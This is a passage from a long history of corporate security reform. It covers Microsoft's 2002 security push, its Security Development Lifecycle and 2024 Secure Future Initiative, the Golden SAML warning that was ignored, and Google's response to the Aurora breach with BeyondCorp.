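Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, congratulated Gates in Fisher's article on the memo. But Schneier also wrote that he had no illusions about a press announcement making Microsoft's products secure. The week after the memo he and Adam Shostack, another security specialist, published a list of changes by which outsiders could judge the company, in Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002). They asked Microsoft to:

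1. separate data from program code, so that an email or document could not carry commands that run automatically;
2. install as few features as possible by default, and let users add others one at a time;
3. split up bundled services, such as file sharing and password management;
4. make software withstand attack better, for instance by running servers without administrator rights;
5. keep records that let owners see what their systems had done;
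6. publish new protocols a year before using them, and change existing ones only for security reasons for a year;
7. have outside experts review its code, and reward independent researchers who found flaws instead of threatening them.

These were good tests because most of them would have required Microsoft to give up something its customers or developers wanted. The company made progress on the second and fourth in Windows Server 2003, where it turned off or reduced more than 30 settings and ran many services with fewer rights. It was much slower on the seventh. It first invited outside researchers to a conference with its engineers in 2005 and, by its own account, began rewarding them in 2011.

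Microsoft was probably right to ignore one of Schneier and Shostack's recommendations, that it drop automatic updates until it could deliver them securely and reliably. They had some reason for concern, because the Windows Update service had five days of trouble that January. Allchin still planned to offer automatic security updates to home users later that year. Code Red had already shown the harm that can result when owners are left to install patches themselves.

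Thurrott reported that Microsoft had issued 48 security bulletins by mid-September 2002 and was on course to beat the previous year's record of 60. Counting flaws would have been a poor early test of the security push, though, because the server release it was meant to improve had not yet shipped.

### What stopped in 2024

In April 2024, shortly after the Board's report, engineering leads at Microsoft were putting security ahead of new features and faster releases, according to The Verge Today's *Microsoft cyber security incidents trust report*. The same article described AI and security as the company's two biggest concerns. That June, Brad Smith wrote in testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives that Nadella had told him improving the security culture was more important even than AI.

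Smith also told Congress that Microsoft had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the work. It had added 1,600 security engineers that fiscal year and planned another 800 positions for the next. Teams in Azure, Windows, Microsoft 365 and the security division took on the work in what the company called "engineering waves", SecurityWeek reported. Microsoft did not say that any of these divisions would stop building features in the meantime.

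A commentator in Thurrott.com's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* (2024) rejected Microsoft's claim that its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) was the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history, because the company had halted development of its core platforms in 2002 and did not do so this time. The criticism has force because a halt settles the tradeoff between security and features for everyone at once. An engineer with no feature deadline does not have to argue with a manager about whether a security fix can wait.

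Microsoft has a good reply, though. The Windows push used about 1,400 years of engineering time, and 34,000 people would put in that much time in about two weeks. That comparison relies on Microsoft's own count, which adds up parts of many people's time. More important, the failures of 2023 were concentrated in the identity system. Pausing the work of thousands of Office or Windows developers for two months would have done little to automate signing key replacement, because few of them worked on that system and the job would take longer than two months.

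### Recall as a test

Windows Recall was an early test of Nadella's order. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024, 17 days after the memo. Recall regularly saves screenshots so that users can search for things they saw earlier. Security and privacy experts objected because an intruder who gained access to the screenshots could see much of what the user had done.

On 7 June Microsoft said it would leave Recall off unless users turned it on, and would require them to sign in by face, fingerprint or PIN to see the pictures. On 13 June, the day Smith testified, it postponed the broad release. The new PCs that Recall was meant to help sell went on sale five days later without it. Microsoft then redesigned how Recall encrypts and isolates the pictures, and did not release it generally until April 2025.

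Smith told Congress that the 7 June change was an example of leaders applying their security principles to a product. Microsoft deserves credit for delaying and redesigning a headline feature at some commercial cost, but it acted after outsiders had complained. Nobody at Microsoft with the power to stop the announcement did so in the 17 days after Nadella's memo, although Bennie Thompson was surely not the only person to notice the contradiction. Most of the design must have predated the memo, so Recall is a fairer test of whether anyone reviewed what they had already built than of what engineers built under the new order.

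### Choosing between a full stop and a reserved share

A company that wants engineers to do more security work can pause all feature work, or reserve part of its engineering time until the security work is done. The best choice depends mostly on what is broken.

| Question | Favours a full stop | Favours a reserved share |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the weaknesses? | Scattered through code that many teams wrote | In a few known systems |
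| Who can fix them? | Most engineers, after a short course | A limited number of specialists |
| How long will it take? | Weeks or a few months | Years |
| Can the product wait? | Yes, because it has not shipped | No, because customers use it every day |
| Do managers respect time set aside for security? | They have taken it back before | They have left it alone |

Windows in 2002 fits the middle column well. Microsoft's identity system in 2023 mostly fits the right-hand one, except in the last row, because Microsoft had kept putting other work ahead of automating key replacement. Engineers' time reserved for security can disappear in the same way, a few days at a time, without any single decision that anyone would notice. To prevent this, a company could name the engineers who will do the work, specify what they should finish, and let only an executive responsible for both features and security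 reassign their time.

Stopping feature work entirely also has weaknesses. Howard warned at the time that if Microsoft did "February and February alone, the initiative would fizzle out". He and Lipner later wrote that the pushes had crammed work that belonged throughout development into a few weeks. Teams with a fixed end date are also tempted to declare themselves finished when it arrives. The .NET team avoided this by stopping until it was satisfied with the product, while the Windows division planned for 30 days and had to run over.

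Even so, Lipner and Howard kept a shorter security push near the end of each product's development, which let engineers examine the finished version, including old code that nobody had changed. Teams that only reserve a share of their time for security can easily miss that code, because they have no plans for it and so aren't likely to spend the reserved time there.

A company can also hold back only one product, as Microsoft eventually did with Recall. This is far less disruptive than halting a division, but someone must have the authority to refuse the release before outsiders complain.

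## Making security a condition of release at Microsoft

The security pushes of 2002 improved the products that Microsoft was about to ship, but did much less for software that customers were already running. Microsoft also did not require teams to repeat the work on their next versions. In 2004, it addressed both problems by changing the default settings of Windows XP in a free update and adopting the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a mandatory set of security tasks for each stage of building and releasing software. Products were not supposed to ship until their teams had completed these tasks.

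### The worms of 2003

Slammer appeared on 25 January 2003, a year and ten days after Gates's memo. It attacked SQL Server, Microsoft's database, through a flaw that Microsoft had patched the previous July. The SQL Server team had since finished its security push, and the resulting update, Service Pack 3, came out the same month as the worm. The update protected against Slammer, according to Directions on Microsoft's *SQL Server Updated Against Slammer* (2003), but customers had only days to install it before the worm struck. Some who installed it had technical problems, which Microsoft fixed in a revised version that spring.

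Many victims did not know they had anything to patch. Microsoft's own programming tools and other companies' products, such as the backup program Veritas Backup Exec, installed a small version of SQL Server as a component. Redmond Channel Partner's *The Changing Face of Microsoft Patch Management* (2007) reported that many organisations were unaware they had the database. An administrator could have patched every database server on the company's list and still had a backup machine infected with Slammer.

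Blaster followed in August and hit home computers as well as companies. About four weeks earlier, Microsoft had patched the flaw that Blaster exploited. But the flaw also existed in Windows Server 2003, which had gone on sale that April after the two-month halt in Windows development, so thousands of newly trained engineers had missed it.

Slammer is weak evidence against the push, since the update that came out of it worked. Blaster is stronger evidence because the push missed the flaw it exploited, though one missed flaw in a product that size is not very surprising. Like Code Red, both worms spread through machines that their owners had not patched, and better code in the next release would not protect those machines.

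### Engineers from the next Windows

Microsoft responded on personal computers with Windows XP Service Pack 2, released in August 2004, and moved engineers off Longhorn, the next version of Windows, to build it. The update turned on a firewall by default to block the kind of uninvited connection Blaster used, and it improved the security of Microsoft's web browser and email program. It was part of Springboard, an initiative to make existing copies of Windows safer at no cost to customers. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *6 Key Security Improvements in Windows Server 2003 SP1* (2005), Microsoft dealt with personal computers before servers because the situation on personal computers was far more critical.

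This was a bigger sacrifice than the 2002 halt in one respect. In 2002 the engineers had been securing products that Microsoft would later sell, whereas in 2004 they were working on a free update to an old product while its successor, Longhorn, was delayed. Longhorn did not reach consumers until January 2007, as Windows Vista, though the project had many other problems.

Mike Nash, a Microsoft vice president, claimed that users of Service Pack 2 were 13 to 15 times less likely to be infected by some of the most common malicious software than users of earlier versions of XP. Internet News' *Has Microsoft Made Security Strides?* reported that he also said Service Pack 2 had half as many critical flaws in its first nine months as the previous service pack. People who install a service pack probably also install patches and run antivirus software, which would explain part of the gap in infections.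 But those habits are unlikely to explain a 13-fold difference, and a firewall that turns on automatically also protects people who would never have turned one on.

### How the push became a rule

In *The Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner, 2010), a conference talk, Lipner said that getting executive support for the permanent process was "surprisingly easy in retrospect". The pushes had achieved enough to make his group credible, and after several worms everyone understood what could go wrong. As Lipner recalled in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, the group briefed senior leaders in 2004 and got their authorisation. The rule took effect that July.

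Lipner described the first version of the rules as "pretty rough". The group had written it quickly, using lessons from the security pushes. It revised the rules every six months until October 2007, then switched to yearly updates to allow more time for testing new tools with the teams that would have to use them. At first, the group had only tools that found flaws. It later added tools that helped the advisers who checked the teams' work, and tools that recorded whether each team had done its tasks, which would be hard to enforce by email across hundreds of products. Lipner considered all three kinds of tools critical.

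The SDL applied to software that was used by organisations, handled personal information or connected to a network. In *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005), Howard said this covered about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped. The exceptions at first included games for very young children, such as the Magic School Bus series, but by 2012 the SDL also applied to products aimed at children. The first products to go through the whole process, in November 2005, were new versions of Visual Studio and SQL Server and a test version of BizTalk Server, which links companies' systems.

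Product teams reasonably worried that new rules would arrive just before they shipped, so Microsoft held each product to the requirements in force when the team registered it for review. But any requirement more than a year old at release applied even if it was introduced after registration. Without this exception, a team could have avoided years of newer rules by registering early and shipping late.

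### From training to threat models

Every engineer whose product fell under the SDL had to take security training each year, and Microsoft tracked attendance up to the vice presidents. A typical course lasted half a day. Lipner and Howard wrote that new graduates, even those who had studied security, were more likely to have learned about cryptography than about the coding mistakes that attackers exploited. They found live classes most effective when a whole team took one just before a push, because everyone then used what they had learned.

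At the start of a project, the team asked the central security group for an adviser, whom Microsoft engineers called a "security buddy". The adviser stayed with the product until release and told its managers whether the security work was on track. The team also agreed on a "bug bar", a written standard for deciding how serious each flaw was and which ones had to be fixed before release. A team can agree on such a standard much more easily a year before the deadline than a week before it, when fixing any flaw could delay the release.

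Next came a threat model, which teams had also made during the 2002 push. Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) describes how a team maps the parts of a system and the data flowing between them, then looks for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. Take a web page that emails customers a link for resetting a forgotten password. A team might come up with the following:

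| Threat | What an attacker or user could do | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as someone else | Guess the code in another customer's link | Use long random codes that soon expire |
| Tampering: changing data | Edit the account name in the link | Find the account from the code alone |
| Repudiation: denying an action | Reset a password and later deny it | Record the time and source of each reset |
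| Information disclosure | Enter email addresses to learn who has an account | Show the same message for every address |
| Denial of service | Request thousands of resets and flood a customer's inbox | Limit requests for each account |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining extra rights | Use the page to take over an administrator's account | Make administrators use a stricter procedure |

To find these flaws, someone has to think about what the page is for and how a stranger might misuse it, because none of them is a typing error that a code scanner would catch. Howard wrote in CODE Magazine that Microsoft did not consider a product's design complete without a threat model. The central security group ranked threat modelling as the most valuable part of the SDL, partly because it prevents flaws that would not appear in any statistics until an attacker found them.

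A threat model covers only the attacks that the people making it think of. During the 2002 push, Microsoft's testers skipped the code that reads files for HyperTerminal, an old communications program, because they did not expect an attacker to use those files.

### Rules for code and tests

Some of the SDL's rules for writing code left little to judgement. Many older functions in the C programming language copy text into a fixed space in memory without properly checking that it fits, the same kind of mistake that had let Code Red into Microsoft's web server. After studying its past security cases, Microsoft banned these functions, even in sample code. *Phase 3*, its 2012 guidance on writing code, recommended a file that makes the compiler flag any use of them. Teams also had to run code analysis tools, record the warnings as bugs, and build their products with settings that make remaining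 flaws harder to exploit, for example by loading a program at unpredictable places in memory.

Fuzz testing means feeding a program large numbers of deliberately damaged files or messages to see whether it fails. Microsoft's *Phase 4*, the guidance on testing, required at least 500,000 such tests on most code that read files from untrusted sources. At least 250,000 of them had to come after the team had fixed the last serious flaw it found. Code that read network traffic had to handle 100,000 malformed messages without an error. Lipner and Howard did not claim that such testing would find every flaw, but a required minimum makes it harder for a team under pressure to decide that it has tested enough.

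The security push was by now a routine step, and teams aimed to finish it in three weeks. They used it to find flaws, which they fixed afterwards. The push also made them review old code. Microsoft acknowledged in its guidance that developers given the choice tended to build new features instead, while attackers would target code of any age.

Before release, each team also needed a plan for responding to flaws found later. The plan had to name three to five engineers, about as many marketing staff and one or two managers, and someone had to be reachable at any hour. The team also listed all the code it had taken from elsewhere, because a flaw in that code would still require a patch. Slammer had shown the risk of not keeping such a list.

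### Who could stop a release

Microsoft's release gate was the Final Security Review, which a product had to pass before it could ship. Microsoft had introduced the review in late 2002 and early 2003, in time to change the default settings of Windows Server 2003. The central security group carried it out, so the reviewers were not responsible for the product's schedule. They rechecked the threat models, the test results, and bugs that the product team had first recorded as security problems but later judged harmless. A busy team can easily persuade itself that such bugs don't need more work.

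During the review, testers tried to break into every major product, but Lipner and Howard did not want teams to rely on this. If the testers found many flaws, the team had done the earlier work badly and was supposed to repeat it, since fixing only those flaws would leave others that the same carelessness had produced.

Microsoft's guidance on release, *Phase 5*, required the security adviser to certify that the product met the requirements. A team that could not meet one of them could ask the adviser for an exception, preferably long before the review, and the adviser could grant it if the overall risk was tolerable. The team then had to record the exception and fix the problem in its next version. If the adviser and the team could not agree, the adviser could not approve the product, and the team had to fix the problem or take it to senior management. To do the latter, the team and the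 adviser wrote a joint account of the risk and the business reasons for accepting it, which went to the executive who ran the business and the executive responsible for security across the company.

The adviser could stop a release, and executives could let it go ahead. This arrangement is sensible because an adviser several levels below a division head would not win many arguments on authority alone, but could force two senior people to accept a risk in their own names. Microsoft treated attempts to avoid the process more severely. A team that falsely claimed the SDL did not apply to its product, or that it had passed the review, failed immediately, and the matter went straight to the executives.

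It would be useful to know how often advisers refused to certify a product and how often executives overruled them. If a security review never delays a release, that may mean that teams are doing excellent work, or that reviewers have learned to give the answer their managers want.

### Did the number of flaws fall?

Lipner and Howard compared the security bulletins Microsoft issued before and after it applied these methods. Each bulletin announces the fix for one or more flaws. Their charts covered a year for Windows and longer periods for two other products. They found the results encouraging but thought it too early for firm conclusions. Howard had given earlier figures in a 2004 post for Microsoft, and the company later published a longer comparison for Windows.

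| Products compared | Count | Period | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | Critical or important bulletins | First 320 days on sale | 40 | 9 |
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | Bulletins, according to Naraine | First year on sale | 62 | 24 |
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | Flaws | First two and a half years | 84 | 49 |
| SQL Server 2000 | Bulletins | 15 months on each side of Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
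| Exchange 2000 | Bulletins | 21 months on each side of Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

The Windows figures for 320 days and for one year do not fit together well. If both count bulletins, Microsoft issued 15 for Windows Server 2003 in about six weeks after issuing only nine in more than ten months. The first-year figures probably count individual flaws. In an interview with Microsoft's press office that November, Howard said there were 63% fewer critical or important flaws in the first year, which is close to the 61% drop from 62 to 24. (Naraine also wrote that the numbers for SQL Server and Exchange were "the same" before and after, which conflicts with Howard's.)

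The improvement also looks smaller over a longer period. Microsoft's figures for two and a half years amount to a 42% drop. If the first-year figures count flaws in the same way, Windows 2000 had another 22 flaws after its first year and Windows Server 2003 had another 25. All of the improvement would then have come in the first year. The push may have removed the flaws that were easiest to find and left the hard ones, or researchers may have been trying harder by 2005.

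That second possibility makes all these counts hard to interpret. If more people were looking for flaws after the worms, the later products faced a tougher test and the counts understate the improvement. But attention also moves between products. If researchers moved from databases to web browsers, SQL Server's count would fall even if its code stayed the same. SQL Server's "before" period was also unusually busy. CERT/CC (2002) noted that Microsoft had published eight bulletins on the product between December 2001 and late July 2002, covering more than a dozen flaws. The count would probably have fallen somewhat from that level whatever the team did.

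The total for all Microsoft products also shows how much bulletin counts can change for other reasons. It fell 40% before the Gates memo, from 100 bulletins in 2000 to 60 in 2001, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). (Thurrott was therefore wrong to call 60 the record.) The total then rose to 72 in 2002 before falling to 51 in 2003 and 45 in 2004.

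Severity ratings are less of a problem than critics suspected. Microsoft had used three levels when it released Windows 2000 and later added a fourth, so comparing the original ratings would have been misleading. In Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004), Howard explained that the company had re-rated the old bulletins under the new rules. Microsoft still assigned the ratings itself, though, and it hoped for a particular result.

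Microsoft also fixed flaws without announcing them, which is why Russ Cooper, who ran the NTBugtraq mailing list, distrusted bulletin counts. Cherry (2002) reported in *Third Service Pack for Windows 2000* that the service pack contained more than 50 security fixes, about half of which had no bulletin and seemed to come from the code review. These unannounced fixes make the counts less reliable, but they are quite good evidence that the push worked, because Microsoft's engineers had found and fixed roughly 25 problems that outsiders had not reported.

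SQL Server has the best long-term record. Webb (2008) reports that Jeff Jones of Microsoft found no security bulletins for SQL Server 2000 from January 2004 to April 2008. Microsoft issued another later that year. Some researchers had surely moved on to newer versions during that period, but lack of interest alone is unlikely to explain four years without a bulletin for a widely used database that a worm had made famous.

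A test that treats two versions alike avoids most of these problems. Microsoft reported in its tenth-anniversary account that outside researchers ran the same fuzz test on several versions of Office and found 126 exploitable flaws in Office 2003 but only seven in Office 2010. The number of people looking for flaws and the rules for rating severity could not affect this comparison, but it favours Microsoft a little because the SDL required teams to run similar tests and fix what they found. The result shows that engineers did this work, but not that Office had become 18 times safer against every attack.

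Outside analysts accepted that Microsoft's software had improved but wanted better measures. Discussing Windows Vista, Pescatore told Computerworld that the number of flaws mattered less than what attackers were targeting and how much trouble patches caused. Dark Reading's *Microsoft's Security Development Life Cycle (SDL) Metrics* argued that Microsoft could and should reveal more about how well the process worked. On the available evidence, the SDL very probably reduced flaws in the products it covered, and the reduction for Windows was closer to half than to the three-quarters in Howard's early figures.

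### How the discipline weakened

Microsoft never abolished the SDL. What changed was the organisation around it and the kind of software it had to control.

In September 2014 Microsoft broke up the Trustworthy Computing group, moving most of its engineering work to the cloud and enterprise division and its policy work to the legal department. The company said the group would keep its responsibility for the SDL. There was a case for putting security specialists closer to the engineers building the cloud, but the central group had been valuable partly because it was removed from product schedules. By 2017 the executive in charge of security for Azure also oversaw the Security Response Center, which handles reported flaws. The centre was inside a business with a product to sell, as it had been in 2001, when it was part of Windows Server marketing.

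The cloud also took away the release date, which was when the gate worked best. A reviewer could hold back a whole boxed product, but engineers change a cloud service all the time, usually in small steps, while customers are using it. Lipner's group had anticipated this, and by 2010 it had a version of the SDL that sorted tasks by how often a team had to do them. Teams did the most critical tasks in every development cycle, did others only once, and took the rest in turn from a "bucket". Microsoft's *Appendix Q* put fuzz testing and the analysis of exposed features in the bucket. Online services also needed a security score of B or better to pass the final review.

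This was a thoughtful adaptation, but a reviewer who can delay one small change has much less bargaining power than one who can delay Windows. Most of a running service is also not under review on any given day. In a more recent description, Microsoft applies the final review to new features and material changes. Similarly, the older rules for service packs applied current requirements only to new features, not the whole product.

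Former employees told ProPublica that priorities shifted as well. Azure was trying to catch up with Amazon, and product managers' pay depended on releasing new things. Nate Warfield, who worked in the Security Response Center for four years from 2016, said Azure engineers were promoted for the "next new shiny thing" rather than for fixing security bugs. The centre received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month and was understaffed. In 2001 its staff had kept a list of other teams' excuses, but Dustin Childs, another former member, said that staff learned to look for ways to reach a verdict of "won't fix". He said they often told researchers that the next version of the product would deal with the problem, though that version could be years away.

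The disgruntled former employees ProPublica interviewed were not a random sample of Microsoft's staff, and several had gone to work for other security companies. But their accounts agree with each other and with what happened to one warning.

### The flaw Andrew Harris reported

Many organisations used a Microsoft product, Active Directory Federation Services, to let employees use cloud services after signing in once on the organisation's own server. The server held a secret key and used it to sign a token for each employee. In 2016, while investigating a break-in at a technology company, Andrew Harris of Microsoft became interested in what an intruder could do with that server. Over the following months he worked out that someone who controlled it could copy the key and forge tokens for any user, leaving little trace in the cloud service. In 2018 he and a colleague realised that a forged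 token would also get around any extra sign-in step, such as a code sent to a phone.

Harris took the problem to the Security Response Center, which declined to act. Its staff reasoned that an attacker would first have to break into the customer's server, which they considered the "security boundary" that mattered. The centre had no formal definition of that term at the time. Researchers who often dealt with the centre had T-shirts made that mocked the phrase.

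Harris then suggested to the team that managed sign-in products that customers turn off the single sign-on feature until Microsoft had a permanent fix. By his account, a manager objected that a public warning would tip off attackers, and that the change could alienate the federal government and hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a huge cloud contract from the Pentagon. Harris remembers the manager calling it "a business decision, not a technical one". Turning off the feature would also have stopped federal employees from signing in to cloud services with the smart cards they were required to use.

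Others soon found the same weakness. The security company CyberArk described it in 2017 and named it Golden SAML, after the language in which the server writes its tokens. Researchers from Mandiant released tools for exploiting it in 2019. Harris warned some customers himself, and the New York Police Department turned the feature off on his advice. He left Microsoft in August 2020. Four months later, the SolarWinds attacks became public. Russian hackers had used Golden SAML in them to steal data from federal agencies. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the feature, as Harris had proposed three years before. It began offering its long-term replacement in 2022.

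Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. A spokesperson said that protecting customers was always the company's highest priority, and that its assessment of the issue had gone through multiple reviews and "was aligned with the industry consensus". Brad Smith had told the Senate in 2021 that the attackers had exploited no vulnerability in a Microsoft product and had used Golden SAML in only 15% of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified by then.

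The point about consensus has some support from an unlikely source, Lavi Lazarovitz of CyberArk. He said that when his firm first described the weakness to about ten researchers from various companies, most of them asked what the big deal was. An intruder with full control of a company's sign-in server can already do enormous damage there. The product was also working as its designers intended, which is presumably why Smith could say it had no vulnerability.

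Even so, Microsoft's decision is hard to defend. It had been selling the cloud as a safer place for data than customers' own servers, and Harris had shown that attackers who broke into these customers' servers could then get into their cloud data. Microsoft could have explained the risk and let each customer decide, as the New York police did, whether to give up single sign-on.

The evidence about motive is weaker than the evidence about the decision. The account of motive comes mainly from Harris's memory of conversations with managers who did not return ProPublica's calls, and he now works for CrowdStrike, a Microsoft competitor. But three former colleagues recalled him complaining at the time, and Nick DiCola, then his supervisor, said that the race to win the cloud market drove product teams' decisions.

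### What a release gate misses

A release gate is good at catching problems that a reviewer can check for before a known date, such as a banned function, a missing threat model, or a test that nobody ran. It can also catch bad designs if the team writes an honest threat model. In *Trustworthy Computing*, his review of the first five years, Howard stressed that many security problems are in the design rather than the code, and told developers to fix old code first.

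Harris's warning concerned a product that had already passed whatever release checks applied to it. His remedy required only a message to customers, not a new release, so no adviser had to sign off. A product team must satisfy the reviewer before it can ship, but after release, anyone who wants a change must persuade the product team, which Harris spent years failing to do. He told ProPublica that Microsoft had nothing like an inspector general to whom he could take a serious problem.

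The release review also could not have caught Microsoft's decision to stop replacing signing keys, which Storm-0558 later exploited, because that decision produced no software to review.

A company could close some of this gap by making approval expire after a year. To renew it, the owner of a running service would have to show that the service met current requirements, including those for keys and old components, or get an executive to sign for the exceptions. Microsoft already had a limited version of this idea in its one-year cap, which stopped slow projects from following old rules indefinitely but applied only until release. With yearly renewal, an executive would have had to sign for the halt in key replacement at least once before the 2023 attack, though they might well have done so, given that manual replacement had helped cause an outage.

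## Removing trust in the office network at Google

By later accounts, the Aurora intruders got into Google in December 2009 through a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, so release gates on Google's own software would have done little to stop them. They then got a long way because Google's office network gave any computer inside it wide access. Google spent most of the next decade removing that access, in a project it called BeyondCorp.

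### From an instant message to the login system

Google confirmed only an outline of the break-in. In its January 2010 post, Google did not reveal which intellectual property the intruders had taken or how it had noticed them.

Most of the other details come from one person with direct knowledge of the investigation, who spoke anonymously to the New York Times. As Markoff (2010) reported in *Cyberattack on Google Said to Hit Password System*, the attack began with an instant message to a Google employee in China. The employee clicked a link to a malicious website, which let the intruders into the employee's computer. From there they reached the computers of a group of software developers at Google's headquarters in California, and then the group's code repository. They seemed to know the developers' names, and may have found them in Moma, an internal directory that described what each employee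 worked on.

The code they copied belonged to Gaia, the system that let users and employees sign in once for almost all of Google's services. The attack took less than two days. The intruders moved the code to computers at Rackspace, a web-hosting company in Texas, and Markoff's source did not know where it went next. Users' passwords do not seem to have been taken, but outside experts worried that the intruders would study the code for flaws that Google had missed. If the source was right, the theft of the code and the interest in activists' mail may have been parts of one plan, since a flaw in Gaia might have given the intruders access to any mailbox. Google's executives declined to comment on the new details, saying they had addressed the theft in their January statement.

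Later accounts describe how the attack worked, but with less certainty. Cybereason's *Operation Aurora Part 1*, a security company's podcast, dates the attackers' work on the browser flaw to April 2009, four months before a researcher reported the flaw to Microsoft. Microsoft planned to fix it in a later update. It released the patch about a week after the security firm McAfee described the attack in January, and admitted it had known of the flaw since September, according to Fandom's *Operation Aurora*. CNCF's *Operation Aurora*, from an open-source software foundation, concludes that the attackers most likely also exploited weaknesses in Perforce, the program Google used to manage its code. It counts more than 34 victims, while Google had confirmed at least twenty besides itself.

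The public record has the least detail on how Google caught the intruders. Its systems raised a series of alerts that December, and the first guess was that a disoriented intern had set them off, according to Literary Hub's *Unmasking the Hackers and Cyber Spies Who Breached Google*. "We weren't trained to think about spies," recalled Heather Adkins, who directed the information security team.

### Why Google named China

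Google told some victims before it told the public. In early January, Stanford officials asked Tenzin Seldon, a 20-year-old student and Tibetan activist, to contact Google because someone had broken into her Gmail account, according to *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity* (Helft and Markoff, 2010).

On 12 January Google announced that the attack had come from China. It called the disclosure unusual and gave security, human rights and freedom of speech as its reasons. In the same post it said it would stop censoring search results on its Chinese site, even if that meant closing the site and its offices in China. It also said that executives in the United States had made the decision without the knowledge of employees in China, presumably to protect them. By March Google had concluded that it could no longer censor its results, and it began sending visitors from its mainland site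 to its Hong Kong site (Google, 2010).

The January post did not accuse the Chinese government. Investigators had traced the attacks to computers at two Chinese campuses, but knew the attackers might have been hiding their location. A leaked US diplomatic cable later cited a Chinese source who said the Politburo had directed the intrusion. This is suggestive, but it is one person's word. By 2022 Walker was willing to describe Aurora as an attack attributed to the Chinese government.

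Walker also said that the other victims either had not discovered the attack or had not wanted to disclose it. Google was more open than they were. It disclosed where the attack came from and who else was at risk, but kept quiet about the theft of its login code, which its own users had most reason to worry about.

The attack seems to have changed minds at Google quickly. Eric Schmidt, then chief executive, said "our entire attitude changed" in a New York Times interview quoted by DV Hardware. Google hired specialists from the National Security Agency. According to Google's *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online*, the company began a complete overhaul of its security team and strategy, at a cost of billions of dollars.

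### What replaced the wall

Under the old design, which Ward compares to a medieval castle, employees away from the office reached the internal network through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that makes a remote computer work as if it were on the office network. Google's engineers decided to treat the internal network as no safer than the public internet and to make each application check who was requesting access.

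Convenience was a motive as well as security. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) explains that by 2011 more employees were working outside the office or on phones, where VPNs were a nuisance. Contractors in the office needed only a few internal services but sat on a network that reached many more. The paper does not mention Aurora, though Walker presents BeyondCorp as a response to it. Both accounts are probably right. The attack made the project urgent, and the wish to work from anywhere gave employees a reason to welcome it.

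| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Device inventory | Records every computer and phone that Google manages, with its assigned owner, software and patches |
| Device certificate | Identifies the device cryptographically, but grants no access by itself |
| Single sign-on | Checks the user's password and second factor, then issues a short-lived token |
| Access proxy | Receives requests for internal applications over the internet, encrypts the connection and logs the request |
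| Trust tiers | Rank devices by their current condition; each application requires a minimum tier |
| Access control engine | Allows or refuses each request, using what Google knows about the user and the device |

Tiers are useful because internal applications differ. Software Engineering Daily's *Google BeyondCorp* (2018) contrasts a phone app showing the company café's menu with the code of the search engine. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues explain in *Design to Deployment at Google* (2016) that Google asks users on highly trusted devices to prove their presence more often. Someone who needs only low-risk applications can therefore use a low-tier device and face fewer interruptions.

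Google also replaced the network in its buildings with an "unprivileged" one, which connects laptops to the internet and a few basic services. An employee at a desk in headquarters now reaches internal applications the same way as an employee in an airport.

### One request and two refusals

Ward describes what happens when an engineer in a coffee shop opens the application that Google uses to review code:

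1. The laptop sends the request to the access proxy and presents its certificate.
2. The proxy does not yet know who the user is, so it redirects the browser to the single sign-on page.
3. The engineer enters a password and a second factor, receives a token, and returns to the proxy.
4. The access control engine checks that the user belongs to the engineering group, that the laptop is a managed device in good standing, and that both have a high enough trust level.
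5. The proxy passes the request to the application if every check succeeds, and refuses it otherwise.

The engine repeats its checks on every request, so an employee who loses the right to use the application is blocked at their next request, even if they are still signed in.

Suppose a thief tries the engineer's password from another computer. The sign-on page also requires a second factor, which the thief may be able to trick the engineer into giving up. Google later reduced that risk with physical security keys. But even with both factors, the thief's computer has no certificate that matches the inventory, so the engine refuses the request. The certificate is difficult to steal if the laptop keeps it in a security chip. If a copy appears on a second machine, Google's systems detect that the machine's other identifiers do not match and lower its trust level.

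BeyondCorp is a weaker defence against an intruder who controls an employee's own computer, as the Aurora attackers did. That computer has a valid certificate and the employee will sign in on it, so the intruder can reach whatever the employee can. An employee in China who didn't need Gaia's code should not have been able to open it, and the new network would have made it harder to move from that employee's machine to the developers'. But an intruder who took over a Gaia developer's laptop could still have read the code. *Building a Healthy Fleet* (King, Janosko and colleagues, 2018) accepts this and calls employees' devices "the new perimeter".

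Access therefore depends on the condition of those devices. If the engineer's laptop misses a non-critical update, the engineer gets a grace period, after which the laptop drops to a lower tier. It can still open some applications but not the code review tool, which requires the highest tier. If the update is critical, or the antivirus software reports an infection, the laptop may be able to reach only the services that repair it. The laptop regains access once the engineer has fixed the problem and the inventory has recorded the change.

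Google can use the same mechanism in an emergency. When it learned of a zero-day flaw in plugins that came with its Chrome browser, the security team wrote a rule sending anyone with an outdated version to a page of update instructions. This gave employees less room to delay than an email asking them to update would have. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) reports that the rule took effect across the company within 30 minutes and that the number of vulnerable browsers fell very quickly.

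### Moving the company off the old network

The engineers began with the inventory of devices, because they could not assess a device they had no record of. The first version drew on a few sources, mostly records that staff kept by hand. The later inventory combined more than 15 sources and took in about three million changes a day. The first access rules largely copied the old ones, so that the engineers could test the new system without disrupting anyone's work.

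They also put a certificate on each user's device and introduced 802.1x, a standard that lets a network identify a device before connecting it. Peck, Beyer and colleagues (2017), in *Migrating to BeyondCorp*, say this took years to deploy fully. Several more years passed before Google could use the inventory to assign each device to a network.

Peck's team considered closing off the old network one server at a time, but thought this would be hard to coordinate and likely to disrupt work. Instead, they built the new network in its final form and moved each device to it when that device was ready.

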